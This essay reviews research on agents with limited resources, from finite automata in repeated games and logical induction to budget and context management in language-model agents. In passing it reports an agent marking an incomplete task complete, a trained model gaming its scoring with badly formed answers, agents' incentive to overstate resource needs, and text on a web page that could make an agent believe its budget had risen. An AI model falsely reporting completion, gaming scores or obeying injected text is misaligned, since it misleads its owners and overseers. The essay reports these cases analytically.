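A commenter under *Embedded World-Models*, a post from MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), makes the same point with formulas for π. Many infinite series add up to π, and knowing that they do doesn't help anyone choose between them, even though some are much closer than others after ten terms. The series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − ... is then off by about 0.1, while another well-known series, 3 + 4/(2·3·4) − 4/(4·5·6) + ..., is off by about 0.0002.

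This was a reply to another commenter, who had argued that a cut-down ideal can work well in practice. A perfect chess player would search every line of play to the end, but a program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays decent chess. I think both commenters are right. The idea of searching came from the ideal, but someone still had to find out that the search works when cut short.

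### When memory and data trade places

An agent with too little memory can need vastly more data. Berg and colleagues' 2023 survey describes a learner that has to discover a secret string of d bits. Each example gives the learner a random set of positions in the string and whether the number of 1s at those positions is odd or even. With on the order of d² bits of memory, the learner can store about d examples and solve them as a system of equations.

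Ran Raz proved that any method for learning a d-bit secret with less than d²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(d/25) examples. For a secret of 1,000 bits, a million bits of memory and about a thousand examples are enough. With less than 40,000 bits of memory, the learner needs at least a trillion examples, so an agent whose memory grows from 10,000 bits to 39,000 still needs at least that many.

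### Agents in a changing world

The economist Andrea Wilson used machines like Hellman and Cover's to model people such as jurors, who hear evidence for some time and then make one decision. As Halpern and colleagues explain, her best machine responds only to the strongest kind of signal for each side and is very unlikely to leave an end state.

The order of the evidence therefore matters. Suppose two five-state machines start one state apart and receive the same signals, misleading ones first. The machine that started nearer the wrong end may reach it and stay there, while the other turns back before reaching it and ends with the right answer. An unlimited agent would only count the signals, so their order would not affect its answer.

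Halpern and colleagues study an agent in a changing environment. In each round, the agent chooses a safe action or a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 0 and no information. The risky action gives a reward of 1 if conditions are good and −1 if they are bad, along with a noisy signal of the conditions, which switch between good and bad with probability 0.001 per round.

The automaton has one safe state, from which it occasionally tries the risky action. Its other states form a row, which it moves up on good signals and down on bad ones. An agent that knew the true conditions in every round would get an average payoff of 0.5. In simulations, the automaton averaged more than 0.15 with two states and more than 0.4 with five. It should leave the ends of the row readily so that it can respond when good conditions turn bad.

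They also prove that the average approaches 0.5 as the number of states grows, provided the probability of a change falls fast enough that its product with the number of states goes to zero. The automaton must also try the risky action much more often than conditions change. If the probability of a change stays at 0.001, even an agent with unlimited memory averages less than 0.5, because it needs a few signals to notice each change.

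### Players who cannot count the rounds

In games, less memory can lead to better results. Unlimited players who repeat the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds always defect. Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that equally selfish players with limited memory can do much better.

Aaronson describes the simplest version, in which each player is an automaton with at least two states but fewer than the number of rounds, N. If both play tit for tat, a player could gain 2, under Halpern and Pass's payoffs, by defecting only in the last round. Its opponent cooperates until then, so the automaton gets the same input in every round. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat its earlier moves. To defect for the first time in round N, it therefore needs N different states, which is more than it has.

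An automaton with fewer states can only defect earlier, and tit for tat then retaliates. For example, defecting in the last two rounds earns 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 3 + 3 = 6. Neither player can gain by switching to another automaton of the permitted size, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

Neyman's theorem also covers automata large enough to count the rounds. *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey, roughly describes a game of n rounds in which mutual cooperation pays 3 and both automata have between n^(1/k) and n^k states. If the game is long enough for the chosen k, some equilibrium gives each player an average of more than 3 − 1/k per round. With k = 3 and a million rounds, the range is 100 to 10^18 states, and the average would be above 2.67.

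A player with 10^18 states can easily count to a million, so the players have to use up each other's states. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this "exhausting" the machine. The two players follow a pattern of moves so complicated that keeping to it takes all their states, leaving none for counting. A single misread move can make the pattern collapse. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) also questions whether such complicated strategies explain why people cooperate.

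The same paper shows that cooperation can arise even when only one player is limited. If using memory reduces one player's payoff but not the other's, the first may play tit for tat while the second cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over 50 undiscounted rounds, the first player earns 142, before the deduction for memory, and the second earns 152. If both had always defected, each would have lost 150.

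Whether these players approach the unlimited ones as their memory grows depends on whether the game also gets longer. If the number of rounds is fixed, more memory eventually brings back constant defection. In a game of n rounds, a player may have to move after any of 2^n − 1 possible histories, and an automaton with a state for each can carry out any strategy. For 50 rounds, this takes about 10^15 states. But if the game gets longer and memory grows only polynomially with its length, near-cooperation remains possible however large both become. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, this holds even if only one of the two automata stays below exponential size.

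The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Two automata that always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever their size.

### Turing machines with limited time and memory

Automata are a crude model of a computer, so other researchers have studied players that are Turing machines with limits on time or memory. Chen and Tang (2015), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, find that working out a good reply to a strategy can be much harder than playing the strategy. If the opponent's strategy runs in polynomial time, deciding whether any reply can reach a given score is NP-complete. Two players with equal computing power may therefore each be unable to work out the best reply to the other.

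Memory causes a similar difficulty. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no constant factor of extra memory is always enough to carry out the best reply to an opponent with limited memory.

Chen and Tang also show that more resources create some equilibria and destroy others. In infinitely repeated games, some pair of strategies is in equilibrium when both players can compute for n² steps, where n is the length of the history, but not when they can compute for n³, because the extra time lets one of them find a better reply. Another pair is in equilibrium only with n³ steps, because carrying out the strategies takes that long. The same happens with any two limits that are far enough apart, so the set of equilibria keeps changing as the limits rise.

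If players are only required to run in polynomial time, a game may have no equilibrium. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) calls this a "computational arms race". In a contest won by the player who computes longer, a player who takes n² steps loses to one who takes n³, who loses to one who takes n⁴, and so on, since there is no largest polynomial. This escalation would stop if players were held to a fixed limit, such as n³ steps.

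An even stronger result concerns the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) describes a polynomial-time strategy for this game, found by Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang. No program playing against that strategy ever gets close to optimal play and stays there, however much time and memory the program has.

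### Believing everything that follows

An agent is logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of what it believes. Ordinary probability theory requires this, because every provable statement must have probability 1 and equivalent statements must have the same probability. An agent that knows the rules of multiplication should then be certain of the prime factors of any 600-digit number as soon as it sees the number.

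*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the probabilities a limited agent calculates cannot obey these laws in general, because obeying them takes computation. It criticises Halpern and Pass, among others, for still using ordinary probability to describe the results of unfinished computations.

One remedy is to include a time limit in the definition of knowledge. *Why explicit knowledge is not enough*, part of a thesis on reasoning with limited resources, replaces "the agent knows this" with "if asked, the agent can reliably derive the answer within n units of time". The word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses, just as hitting a target a kilometre away once doesn't mean that someone has the ability to hit it. On this definition, a person might know the product of two 3-digit numbers within a minute but not within a second. But estimating how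 long an answer will take requires knowing the agent's speed and the question's difficulty.

Logical induction, by contrast, keeps probabilities. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, imagine a stock for every mathematical statement, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy and sell. If it gives a statement a probability of 50%, anyone can buy a share from it or sell it one for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a separate process keeps proving theorems.

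The prices count as a logical inductor if, roughly, no polynomial-time trading strategy can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The agent can therefore make mistakes, but it can't keep making a mistake that such a strategy can exploit.

Suppose a short program prints an endless list of true statements, each with a proof so long that it will take years to find. If infinitely many of them had prices below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents, and then buy another. Its profits would grow without limit, which the logical induction criterion rules out, so prices on the list must approach $1 long before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that, given enough time, a logical inductor learns from patterns in the evidence, and that it comes to trust its own reasoning.

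### No promise about any particular day

All these guarantees concern the long run and ensure little about any given day. The original paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), proves that a market that differs from a logical inductor on only finitely many days is still a logical inductor. Replacing the prices of the first million days with nonsense would therefore leave a market that still satisfies the criterion.

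No general method can calculate when prices become accurate, either. Suppose a program could compute, for every statement, a day by which its price is within 25 cents of its final value. Then we could write a program D that looks up the price of "D answers yes" on that day, and answers no if the price is at least 50 cents and yes otherwise. D always stops, so its answer is provable and the final price must be $1 or $0. The price on the computed day must therefore be above 50 cents if D answers yes and below 50 cents if D answers no. But D does the reverse, which is a contradiction.

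This doesn't rule out useful bounds for particular kinds of statements. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks. The theory also gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do, so it can't show that a system lacks some ability.

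Running time makes matters worse. The commenter who brought up π observes that logical induction compares the agent with polynomial-time trading strategies, but the algorithm that sets the prices takes longer than polynomial time, so it is slower than the traders it is supposed to guard against. An agent with 30 seconds to decide whether to rely on a mathematical claim can't run the algorithm for long, and nothing guarantees that the price it has by then is any good.

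### From beliefs to decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends this approach to choices. It points out that logical omniscience is contradictory, as well as unrealistic, if the environment can contain a description of the agent, as in any game where the other players predict what the agent will do.

Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. If a hypothesis promises a reward of 7 but following it has earned 4 on average, the agent stops relying on it but still tests it from time to time.

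Like logical induction, the requirement sets no deadlines. An agent that tests a hypothesis on decisions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 tests in its first million decisions, but it tests the hypothesis infinitely often if it keeps making decisions forever. An agent that starts testing only after its first million decisions can also meet the requirement.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games between such agents. Folk theorems typically allow a wide range of outcomes, so even in the limit there may be no single way of playing for limited agents to approach.

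### Which ideals can guide a design

In the coin problem, limited agents converge on the ideal quickly enough for the theory to be useful. For example, a designer can use Hellman and Cover's formula to calculate that a machine needs 13 states to keep its error to at most 1%. Halpern and colleagues' automata also converge if the world changes slowly enough, and five states were enough to do well in their simulations.

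The guarantees of logical induction and bounded inductive rationality hold in the limit, so a designer can't use them to decide how much time or memory to provide. The same is true of Levin search, whose constant can be 2^100, and of asymptotic bounded optimality unless its constant can be shown to be small. These theories are more useful for rejecting bad designs. For example, an agent that keeps losing to the same efficient trader has a fault that more computing time should remove. Even when the rate is known precisely, the ideal may be out of reach in practice. With less than a certain amount of memory, a learner trying to identify a secret string needs more examples than it will ever see.

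The unlimited ideal can be misleading in games. In a million-round prisoner's dilemma, near-cooperation is possible between two programs of any size they could really have, but modelling them as unlimited players predicts constant defection. An automaton would need about 2^1,000,000 states to be able to play every possible strategy, more than any computer could hold. Against Fortnow and Whang's strategy, adding resources never brings a program's replies reliably close to the best one.

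A limited agent can also approach the ideal's accuracy and still behave differently. As Wilson's machines gain states, their error falls towards zero, but at every size their answer can depend on the order of the evidence. We can therefore use the ideal to predict how often such an agent will be right, but not reliably what it will do when the early evidence is misleading.

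## Should an agent manage its own resources or be managed from outside?

An operating system manages programs from outside by limiting how much memory and processor time each running program, called a process, can use. If a process exceeds its limit, the operating system refuses further requests or stops it. Some systems send a warning first, so that a well-written program can save its work. The limit doesn't depend on what the process is for, so a cap on processor time stops a nearly finished payroll run as well as a program stuck in an endless loop.

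Managing resources from outside works well when someone can estimate a program's needs beforehand. It also protects the machine's other users, because the operating system measures usage itself rather than relying on reports from the process.

### From limits to budgets

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), the computer scientist Ian Foster argues that agents should have budgets they can reason about, because a limit only determines when an agent must stop. He distinguishes a process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal and works out the steps as it goes. An agent therefore has to keep deciding how much computation, money and human attention to devote to its next decision, and how much risk to accept. "Managing its own bounds is part of its computation", he writes. With a budget, an agent can devote more resources to a valuable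 goal than to a trivial one.

One of his examples is an agent that looks after a company's cloud servers. It detects a fault, rents extra machines and runs diagnostic tools, and the company finds out what this cost only after the money is gone. Foster sees four problems in replacing limits with budgets:

- Someone has to specify the budget, which may combine money, time, computation and the risk of a mistake that nobody can undo. An instruction to finish by noon and spend less than $50 doesn't tell the agent whether to pay $20 to finish an hour earlier.
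- Enforcement has to come before the spending. Stopping a process frees its memory, but stopping an agent doesn't refund its purchases.
- An agent that is running low should degrade gracefully, by simplifying its approach, accepting a poorer result or asking for more.
- Ending a run can throw away plans and knowledge that the agent has built up, so someone has to weigh that loss against the cost of letting it continue.

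Some work already exists on enforcing budgets in advance. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planner that uses a trained model to simulate what paid tools would return. The planner estimates the future cost of a plan before the agent commits to it.

Foster's paper is a proposal without a formal model. Its conceptual decomposition describes an agent by its goal, its way of generating plans, its memory and its interface with the environment. It doesn't include time or money, and Foster leaves open how budgets would interact with the four parts. Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality at least includes the machine the agent runs on.

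### A memory edited from outside

Most of the recent evidence comes from agents built on language models. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The agent sends the model its whole history at every step, so a long task eventually fills the window. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, puts the window at 200,000 tokens for current models and perhaps a million for the most advanced. An academic paper takes about 10,000 tokens, so thirty papers are too much for most models.

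The usual remedy is compaction, in which a separate process shortens the history. Waites built such a process. It watches the agent's token count, and when the count passes 150,000, it does the following:

1. It tells the agent to pause and accept no new input.
2. It asks for the contents of the agent's memory.
3. It has another language model summarise them.
4. It replaces the memory with the summary.
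5. It tells the agent to resume.

The process waits for the agent to acknowledge each command before sending the next. Otherwise, a new message could arrive after the process has read the memory and be lost when the process overwrites the memory.

In a test, Waites set the threshold to zero so that a single message triggered compaction. The summariser reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. When he then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it correctly explained what compaction is but said it hadn't happened yet. When he asked whether its context contained a summary, it said yes and described the summary accurately. It said the system had provided the summary at the start of the conversation as a kind of briefing.

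According to Waites, the agent would have needed to remember a time before the summary existed to get this right, but compaction had erased that memory. He then added the number of compactions so far, as one line in the information the agent receives with each message. With the same model and prompts, the agent answered that there had been one.

This is one demonstration with one agent, not a controlled study, and the agent only had to read the number to answer correctly. Waites suggests that the count would also help an agent judge how far to trust its memory, but he doesn't test this. The danger he points to is still plausible, because an agent that isn't told its memory has been shortened has no reason to check for missing information.

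Waites gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The gambling problem drops out of the summaries, which retain the talk about sport, so the chatbot provides betting tips when the person asks for them. Waites's remedy is "pinning", in which the agent or the user marks a document and the compaction process copies it word for word.

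### Who should shorten the history?

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, let the agent decide when to compact its history. Their agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and could call one tool to summarise its history and another to search the original messages, which stayed on disk. They compared it with systems that summarise the history whenever it passes a fixed threshold.

On 150 difficult research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus test, an agent with no context management answered 57.0% correctly. Two systems that managed context when it reached a threshold scored 60.8% and 61.4%, and an agent that chose for itself when to do so scored 63.5%. The agent's lead over the better threshold system is only about three questions, and it may have little to do with timing, because the agent could recover its original messages and the threshold systems had discarded theirs.

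Training made a larger difference. A bigger model reviewed the agent's attempts and marked where it should and shouldn't have compacted. After training on these corrections, the agent answered 72.7% correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software faults, the threshold systems resolved 47.5% and 48.0%, slightly less than the 48.9% resolved with no management. The agent that managed its own context resolved 50.8% before training and 53.0% after.

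Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They left four agents unchanged and trained a separate, much smaller model to edit each agent's context after every step. The table shows both studies' results on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Who edits the context | No editing | Untrained editor | Trained editor |
|---|---|---|---|
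| The agent itself (Qwen3.5-9B) | 57.0% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| The agents themselves (average of four) | 24.2% | 25.7% | – |
| A separate model (same four agents) | 24.2% | 22.0% | 33.6% |

The first row can't be compared directly with the other two because the studies used different agents. But in both studies, training the editor made more difference than choosing who did the editing. The result in favour of the separate model compares a trained model with agents that did their own editing without training. Without training, the separate model made the agents perform worse on average.

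The results also varied widely between agents, which the averages don't show. One of the four, Qwen3-Max, did slightly better when it pruned its own context (37.3%) than with the trained outside editor (36.7%). Pruning its own context lowered another agent's score, Kimi-K2's, from 18.6% to 16.9%, while the outside editor raised it from 18.6% to 36.2%.

Yi and colleagues found that editors trained for stronger agents kept more of the raw history, and that an editor worked best on new agents about as capable as the one it was trained with. An outside editor of an agent's context apparently has to be fitted to the agent, whereas a page-replacement rule such as LRU can be used for any program without any knowledge of that program.

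The benefit also depends on the task. In *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, Franke (2026) gave an agent a tool for replacing earlier tool outputs with short notes, while the software archived the originals. In one case, the agent had to find the cause of a failing checkout page in a noisy system and then do an unrelated programming task. It finished with about 232,000 tokens in its context, compared with 912,000 for an agent that kept everything. The estimated cost fell from about $4.38 to between $1.28 and $1.44.

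Both agents passed the two main tests, but the one that archived its results took 17% longer and made 185 requests to the model instead of 121. Archiving saved nothing when the task was to build an application, and in an earlier case the archiving agent's work was worse. Franke ran only one session per condition in the main comparisons, so these are case studies, but they suggest that archiving helps most when a task produces a lot of output the agent needs to read only once.

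### Telling an agent its budget

To manage a budget, an agent presumably has to know what it is. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested whether this knowledge helps. They gave a coding agent 136 short programs to repair, four times under each of five conditions. In three of the conditions, the software ended the run at 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Across these three conditions, the agent's instructions contained either a sentence stating the budget, a neutral sentence of similar length saying the task was part of a batch, or no extra sentence.

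| Condition | Repairs completed | Tokens per completed repair |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no sentence | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget sentence | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap, no sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget sentence | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap reduced the success rate by 20 points and the tokens per repair by a factor of almost 12. Telling the agent about the cap did not help. The success rate was 2.8 points lower with the budget sentence than with the neutral one, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Under a tighter cap, it was 4.2 points lower. Reporting the remaining tokens after every turn also made little difference. The agent completed 58.0% of repairs with these reports and 58.7% with a neutral message.

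Without the neutral sentence, the study would have seemed to show that telling the agent its budget raises success by 4.4 points. Nobody knows why a sentence about batches helps an agent repair programs. The study tested only one neutral sentence, so the effect may be specific to its wording.

The main model was a compressed open model with 30 billion parameters, and a weaker one repaired nothing under any cap, so stronger models might make better use of the information. The task also left little to manage, because an agent with room for about two attempts can do little except retry.

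Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents more to decide in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They limited each agent's tool calls and, after each call, showed some agents how many remained. On 500 real software faults, with a limit of 50 calls, Gemini 3 Flash Preview resolved 36.8% without the count and 55.4% with it. Both versions used about 46 calls on average. With a limit of 70, it resolved 63.0% without the count and 70.0% with it.

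The display helped less with web research. Across three models and three sets of questions, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Agents without the display often stopped long before they had to. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, made on average about 14 of the 100 searches it was allowed.

These agents received advice as well as numbers. In the web tests, the instructions recommended three to five varied searches at once while more than 70% of the budget remained, and a single focused search when it fell below 30%. The coding agents got an adapted version of the same prompt. Liu and colleagues had no neutral text for comparison, so one can't separate the effects of the numbers, the advice and simply adding text. Still, the gain of 18.6 points is much larger than the 7.2 points that Nabi and colleagues got from their neutral sentence. One plausible explanation is that an agent that knows its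 budget is running out submits the repair it has, while an agent that doesn't know is still testing when the software stops it.

An agent with a large budget may still use it badly. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens each to turn the abilities of a language model into something that takes fewer resources to run. Many were still working when the software stopped them, and some of these did substantially better when allowed to continue. But one agent handed in a partial file with 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

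### Estimating what a task still needs

In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, agents with no cap and no extra sentence failed in 144 of 544 runs. In 136 runs, the agent kept going until it reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs used most of the tokens in that condition. An agent that could recognise a hopeless task would save most of those tokens while still making the repairs that a low cap prevents.

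Lin, Wang and colleagues (*BAGEN*, 2026) tested how well agents can do this. They recorded runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software faults and warehouse management. Then they replayed each run, one turn at a time, to the model that had produced it. At each turn, the model had to give a range for the resources it would still need or declare that it could no longer finish.

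In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run. Performance on a task correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with skill at predicting its outcome.

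An outside manager can estimate future resource use with simple arithmetic. If a warehouse has spent $40,000 in 4 of 12 turns, it will spend another $80,000 at the same rate. In the warehouse task, the agents' inside knowledge usually helped them predict how much space they would need better than this method did, but often gave them no advantage in predicting how much money they would spend.

Even late warnings were useful. If the software had stopped each run at the first declaration that the task was impossible, it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But these figures come from replayed runs, and in a live run each request for an estimate would also use tokens.

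Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates for the puzzles. Training on worked examples raised its accuracy in predicting whether it would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the number of tokens was harder. Before training, the model's ranges contained the true number 10.5% of the time. Training on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning raised this to 47%.

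Reinforcement learning alone failed completely. The model either labeled everything impossible or exploited the scoring with badly formed answers. In tests with other small models and tasks, a model trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of its score on another.

This training concerns how much more reasoning and action a task will need. To choose how long to reason, an agent must also estimate the value of computation, which the experiment doesn't cover.

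### Dividing the work

An agent has information about its task that an outside manager usually lacks. In Franke's debugging case, the agent could put a log aside once it had ruled out a suspected cause. A process that only counts tokens can detect that the context is nearly full, but it can't identify which log is no longer needed.

The needs of other users are a good reason to keep some control outside the agent. If every extra minute slightly improves an agent's result, its task gives it no reason to stop when another program is waiting. An agent that controls its own limit may also be open to manipulation. Foster points out that agents interpret a web page with the same machinery they use for their owner's instructions. Someone could therefore write on a page that the budget has gone up, and the agent might act on it. A counter outside the agent would be unaffected because it doesn't read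 the page.

But this protection depends on the counter following a fixed rule as well as being outside the agent. The summariser in Waites's system and the editor trained by Yi and colleagues are language models that read the agent's history, including any web pages in it, so text on a page could mislead them too.

The obvious compromise is for a simple outside process to enforce a limit on total resources while the agent decides how to use them. Parts of this already exist. Franke's agent chooses which tool results to archive, but the software prevents it from archiving the user's instructions. In the stopping rule that Lin and colleagues tested, the model predicts whether it can still succeed, and a fixed rule uses that prediction to determine whether to stop.

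Someone still has to set the total, and the agent can't do that from knowledge of its task alone. The cap in Nabi and colleagues' experiment saved about 9,500 tokens per run but resulted in one fewer repair every five runs, a saving of about 47,000 tokens per lost repair. Whether that is a good trade depends on the price of tokens and the value of a repair, which are the owner's concern.

The agent could request more resources when it runs short. All the models tested tended to underestimate their needs, so their first requests would often be too small and they would have to ask again. An agent that benefits from every extra token also has an incentive to overstate its needs. This is one argument for making programs pay for what they use, as in Drexler and Miller's markets.

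Memory needs a similar division. Pinning lets the agent protect what matters from an outside summariser, but compaction can't recover the space that pinned text takes up. If an agent in Waites's system pinned just over 150,000 tokens, the token count would stay above the threshold after every compaction, and each new message would trigger another compaction. So the outside process would have to limit how much the agent can pin, and the agent would choose what to pin within that limit.
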